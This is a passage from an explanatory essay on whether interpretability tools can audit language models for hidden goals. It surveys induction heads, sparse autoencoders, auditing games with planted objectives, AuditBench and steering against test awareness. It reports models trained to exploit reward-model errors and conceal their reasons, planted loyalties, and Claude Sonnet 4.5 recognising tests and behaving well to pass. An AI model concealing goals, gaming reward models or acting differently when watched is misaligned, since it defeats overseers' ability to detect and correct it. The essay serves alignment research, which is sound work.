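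*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026), the most recent test, found the same split as Yin and Steinhardt in three models of the 3-billion-parameter class. Few-shot learning depended more on function-vector heads, and the difference in loss depended more on induction heads. Two of the models had unusual architectures and relied on induction heads more than the standard model did. One started with four layers and grew during training by copying its own layers, and the other applied some of its layers twice. In the model that grew, ten of the twelve strongest induction heads descended from two early ones. A circuit's importance can depend on how developers built the model, so an auditor could not assume that a finding from one architecture holds for another.

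### Could the 2022 study have found an optimizer?

A mesa-optimizer is an optimization process that a network learns during training and then runs internally. Safety researchers worry that it might pursue a different objective from the one developers trained the network on. In-context learning is an obvious place to look for a mesa-optimizer, since the model's behaviour improves while its weights stay fixed. Olsson and colleagues concluded that induction heads were the main mechanism for in-context learning, at least in small models, and added: "We did not observe any evidence of mesa-optimizers."

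For two-layer attention-only models, these findings are some evidence against a separate optimizer. The researchers had derived how the induction heads worked, and almost all in-context learning disappeared without them, so a separate optimizer could account for little of it. In the large models, they measured how heads behaved on random tokens and how well the models predicted ordinary text. These measurements could have missed an optimizer in the MLP layers. They could also have missed one that ran only on rare inputs, because it would barely affect an average over 10,000 examples.

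An optimizer could also look like an induction head. von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, trained small transformers to predict sequences of vectors that followed simple mathematical rules. They found that the models learned to fit a matrix Φ to the sequence so far, by reducing the error in predicting each vector *s* from the one before:

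L(Φ) = Σₖ ½‖sₖ₊₁ − Φsₖ‖²

The simplest model, a single layer with simplified attention, carried out one step of gradient descent on this error almost exactly. In standard transformers, the first layer combined each token with the one before it, as a previous-token head does. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore suggest that the mechanism Olsson and colleagues saw forming in language models may be the first part of an optimizer.

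A short calculation shows how hard the two could be to tell apart. If Φ starts at zero, one step of gradient descent with step size η gives this prediction at position *t*:

Φsₜ = η Σₖ sₖ₊₁(sₖ · sₜ)

Suppose each token has a vector of length 1, at right angles to every other token's vector. Then sₖ · sₜ is 1 wherever the current token occurred before and 0 elsewhere, so the prediction is a sum of the tokens that followed those occurrences. An induction head makes the same prediction. Olsson and colleagues identified induction heads with a test on random tokens, whose vectors are nearly at right angles if they have enough dimensions, so the test might not distinguish induction heads from this optimizer. The two methods differ more clearly when tokens are similar but not identical, because an induction head relies on the closest matches while the optimizer fits a rule to the whole sequence.

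The experiments used artificial sequences, and the internal objective was to predict the next vector, which is also what the researchers had trained the models to do. The results are therefore not evidence that language models contain a dangerous optimizer. The researchers could recognise the optimizer because they had first worked out mathematically what it would look like, then checked the trained models for it, but an auditor looking for a hidden goal would not know the objective in advance.

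## Tests on models with a hidden goal

Researchers can test auditors by planting a goal in a model and not telling them what it is. In the main trials of this kind, the auditors did not have to read single neurons, which superposition makes hard to interpret. They could use a sparse autoencoder, the tool that Gorton applied to InceptionV1. It turns a vector of activations *x* into a much longer list of feature activations *f*, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the vector as x̂. In the basic version, training minimises this quantity:

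loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector, the second penalises active features, and λ sets the balance between them. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, published on its Transformer Circuits Thread in October 2023, Anthropic's interpretability team used the method to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. The team later did the same for commercial models, and features replaced neurons as the unit that researchers interpret.

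### The auditing game

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a game that Samuel Marks and colleagues, including Olah, ran as practice for alignment audits, which investigate whether a model has goals its developers did not intend. A red team planted a goal in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. Four other teams then tried to find it.

The goal concerned reward models, which are AIs that learn to imitate human judgement and score a chatbot's responses during training. The red team invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They trained Haiku on documents that presented these errors as real, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. Haiku also exploited the other five, and new errors that the researchers introduced only during testing. These behaviours had nothing in common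 except the high scores they were supposed to earn, so the researchers concluded that Haiku was pursuing high scores in general. At first Haiku readily admitted this, so the red team trained it never to give its reasons, partly by teaching it that reward models penalise such admissions.

The four auditing teams had different levels of access to the model and its training data. Three could search a representative sample of the data, and the fourth had none. After a period of open investigation, each team learned of one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its cause and list the others. The three teams with data succeeded and the fourth failed.

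All three teams succeeded by finding the small set of training documents that described the errors. They could then read the full list in those documents or ask the model for everything it knew about the subject. Anthropic calls access to the data crucial but advises against drawing strong conclusions from only four teams.

Behavioural tests had already given the auditors some clues. The model rated itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. When auditors started its answer with a secret scratchpad, it sometimes continued with a reminder not to mention reward models.

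The fastest team used a sparse autoencoder and needed one researcher for 90 minutes. It gave the model prompts such as "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and searched the features they activated until it found one for errors in reward models. The training texts that activated this feature most strongly led the team to the documents.

This seemed to show that an auditor could extract information that the model had learned but would not output. Marks and colleagues then tried semantic search, which ranks documents by how close they are in meaning to a query. It found the documents equally well with the same prompt as the query, without using the model's internals.

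The autoencoder did better when the researchers started from a behaviour. An auditor who searches the training data for a chocolate omelette finds recipes. But while the model was writing such a recipe, features for reward-model errors were active alongside those for cooking. The researchers turned the reward-model features on and off and established that they helped cause the model to add chocolate. Internal evidence can therefore connect a behaviour to a cause that doesn't appear in the text. However, the researchers already knew the cause when they made this comparison, and Anthropic concluded that the work did not yet show whether interpretability helps audits in practice.

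### The same goal in another model

A goal that arises by accident may have no documents that describe it. In the game, such documents existed, and the researchers had trained the autoencoder on them, so it could learn a feature for the goal's subject. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) planted the same goal in Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, and examined the model with an existing autoencoder that had not been trained on such documents.

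They also tried two behavioural methods that had worked on Haiku. One has the model write the user's side of a conversation, and the other has it complete a third-person description of the assistant. On Haiku, these had revealed information about the errors in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples, respectively. They revealed almost nothing on the new model after it was trained against confession.

The researchers then listed the 20 features that were most active at the start of the assistant's turn. One of them was also active on the documents about the errors and at the points where the model exploited an error, for instance by adding needless decimal places or telling the user to vote. But in the original Llama, this feature had mainly responded to chemistry and other technical text, so its usual meaning would not have led an auditor to reward models. Sheshadri and colleagues knew what they were looking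 for and did not run a game. They said they were unsure whether the feature would have helped someone who didn't know what to look for.

### Tracing the goal's circuits

An active feature shows that a model represents something, but not how the model uses it. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, again including Olah, studied this with attribution graphs in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). An attribution graph maps the features that contributed to one output on one prompt, and how they influenced each other.

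To draw an attribution graph, the researchers first train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLP layers using sparse features. The match is never exact, so they add the difference back as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. They also copy the model's attention patterns without explaining them. In the resulting replacement model, they can calculate how strongly each feature affects later ones. They then drop the weak connections and group related features by hand.

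When Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph runs from Dallas to Texas, and from Texas and "capital" to Austin. Since the graph describes the substitute model, the researchers tested it on the real one. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

Lindsey and colleagues applied the same method to the model with the planted goal. Outside dialogues, one feature responded almost only to text about the invented errors. But when they gave the model 100 short questions and statements formatted as conversations with an assistant, the feature was active every time. Without that format, it was active for only one, a request for a poem. They inferred that training had tied the errors to the assistant character itself.

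They then suppressed this and related features to see what would happen to the model's behaviour:

| Behaviour | Did the model train on it? | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a verse about the poem it has written | No | about 48% | about 12% |
| Tells a user asking about law schools to call 911 | No | 42% | 6% |
| Tells the same user to vote | Yes | 56% | 0% |
| Names the best ingredient for soup | Yes | "Chocolate" | "Vegetables" |

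The graph for the soup answer was less clear than this result suggests. The path from the goal features to "chocolate" was weak, and stronger paths came from ordinary cooking features, such as one for herbs. Training had apparently made adding chocolate a habit as well as a means to a high score. An auditor who started from this answer might have found the habit and stopped looking. The untrained behaviours are more clearly linked to the goal, but an auditor of a real model would not know which ones were untrained.

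This is good evidence that attribution graphs can show how a hidden goal produces behaviour, but weaker evidence that they can find one, because the researchers knew the goal and had trained the transcoder on text that described it.

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They warned of a "very significant likelihood" that the method would miss a computation that matters for safety. As a rough illustration, suppose a model has a 10% chance of having a hidden goal, and an audit would detect the goal a quarter of the time and never raise a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance that the model has a hidden goal is still 7.7%:

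(0.1 × 0.75) ÷ (0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9) ≈ 0.077

### Internal and behavioural tools compared

A single planted goal can't show which tools work best in general. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and a secret loyalty, planted in versions of Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers made four models for each behaviour, 56 in all, by combining two ways of planting it (example conversations or invented documents) with two ways of training the model not to confess.

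The auditor was an AI agent that could always chat with the model. The researchers tested it with 13 configurations of tools, 16 times on each model. It could submit up to ten guesses and succeeded if any was right, which is a generous standard.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded about 37% of the time. The best tools were behavioural and raised this above 50%. With these tools, another AI model writes many varied prompts, and the agent sees how the target responds to all of them. One target praised the work of Anthropic's researchers but treated everyone else normally. When the agent had this target write the user's messages, some began by claiming to come from an Anthropic researcher, which revealed the trigger.

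Internal tools had mixed results. The best were activation oracles, language models that answer questions about another model's activations. In one group of models, they raised the success rate for detecting opposition to AI regulation from 0% to 88%. Sparse autoencoders helped less overall, but they could also expose this behaviour where chatting with the model had failed. The agent received a list of the features most active on 50 ordinary prompts, saw several about AI governance, and asked the model about that topic.

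Some tools produced the right evidence, but the auditing agent still failed because it used them too seldom, followed false leads, or mistook the hidden behaviour for an incidental quirk. This makes it hard to judge the tools by these scores, since a better auditor might get more from the same features. It also supports the worry that people may not recognise a goal when they come across it.

Behaviours planted by training on documents were also much easier to find than those planted by training on conversations. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that, for auditing games in general, it's unclear whether a tool's benefit on planted behaviours carries over to natural ones. The benefit on natural behaviours could be smaller, because planted ones may leave unusually clear traces. For internal tools it could also be larger, because companies train the answers of their released models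 much more heavily than researchers train these test models, which may remove behavioural clues first.

### An audit with no known answer

When a company audits a new model, nobody can tell the auditors afterwards whether they were right. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes such a case at Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed misaligned behaviour 0% of the time in Anthropic's existing alignment tests, but it had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass.

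Anthropic's researchers dealt with this by steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations or subtracting one from them. They obtained the vector from a single pair of prompts:

v = a(test) − a(real use)

Here *a* stands for the activations on each prompt. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, said that one prompt was along the lines of "you're in a test" and the other told the model it was talking to a real user. When the researchers subtracted the vector during the tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

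This resembles the case that worried Olah, in which a model passes a test because it detects that it is being tested. However, the researchers used the model's internals to repair a behavioural test, not to read a goal from them. The 8% is not a reliable estimate of how the model behaves in real use, because steering only partly solved the problem and changing a model's activations can have side effects. The DeepMind post describes ruling out such side effects as a core difficulty in this kind of work.

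Only Lindsey and colleagues traced a hidden goal through a circuit, and they already knew what the goal was. The auditing game, its replication and the internal tools in the 2026 benchmark instead used autoencoder features, steering and other ways of examining activations. The audit of Sonnet 4.5 did not depend on circuits either.

### The dispute over full understanding

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that developers need something like an MRI scan for AI. What a model says is poor evidence when developers are trying to detect deceit. He said Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He would bet strongly that a true "MRI for AI", which would work on even very advanced models, would exist within five to ten years. He feared that this would be too late, because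 AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive in 2026 or 2027.

Amodei based his optimism on the recent work on circuits and on the auditing game, but most features had probably not been found yet. Anthropic had found over 30 million in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, and he thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. That would put the share found at 3% or less. The earlier calculation assumed that auditors had read 30% of the features, which gave them a 17% chance of missing a goal that involves five features. If they had read only 3%, and the other assumptions stayed the same, that chance would rise to about 86%.

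Nanda had worked with Olah on the 2021 framework for reading transformers but no longer shared this hope. Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours in 2025, reported that Nanda considered the field's most ambitious vision "probably dead" and saw no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking.

His team's post gives several technical reasons. Autoencoders leave an error that shows no sign of going away. When researchers remove one component of a network, others may take over its work, making it hard to see what the removed one did. Newer systems also act over many steps and use outside tools, which makes the algorithm much more complicated than a single pass through the network.

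Researchers also have no known answer to check their interpretations of a model against, unless they planted one. The DeepMind team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and found designs that reduced the error, but could not say what a smaller error meant for anything it wanted to do.

Researchers who understood 99% of a model still could not rule out a hidden goal in the remaining 1%. They could discard the part they didn't understand and run the rest, much as Olah hoped to replace pieces of a network with handwritten ones. But this would work only if the rest remained useful and they understood it precisely enough to rule out unwanted behaviour in it.

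Behavioural tests cannot prove that a model has no hidden goal either, so these objections are a reason to combine methods rather than rely on behaviour alone. If behavioural tests miss 20% of hidden goals, internal tests miss 50%, and their failures are independent, together they miss 10%. The failures would not be independent if a model could hide its goal from both. Nanda says interpretability is no "silver bullet", but he thinks it can help, for example by showing why a model did something alarming, such as putting a security flaw into monitoring code.

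In late 2025, his team announced that complete reverse-engineering was no longer its main aim. It now judges its methods by proxy tasks, which are experiments with a measurable result that stands in for a safety problem. One example is finding a planted goal. The team tries the simplest methods first, partly because of its experience with autoencoders. It had expected classifiers built on autoencoder features to handle unfamiliar data better than linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained directly on activations, but they mostly did not.

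Nanda concluded that autoencoders are good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but work less well than probes and steering when researchers already know which concept they want. That would make autoencoders useful in audits where the hidden goal is unknown. But the agent in the 2026 benchmark didn't know what it was looking for either, and it did best with varied prompts.

Leo Gao's reply, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, defended full reverse-engineering. He thought claims that the programme had failed were greatly exaggerated, since researchers were finding circuits that were simpler and more faithful to the model. He also argued that understanding a mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is going on. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected to the demand for a practical plan, arguing that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted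 how their theories would change the world, especially before they had developed them. This is a fair defence of basic research, but it doesn't show that the research will produce useful results in time, and the DeepMind team wants results within about ten years.

Lindsey and colleagues defended their method in terms closer to an auditor's needs. They argued that a simple probe may be enough to test a guess about how a model works, but they expect guessing to become the harder part as models grow more capable. Their graphs can reveal mechanisms that nobody had proposed. They nevertheless called their method a stepping stone and doubted that transcoders would be the best tool in the long run. Olah, a co-author, had said in his 2023 talk that interpretability might be "merely very hard but not impossible".
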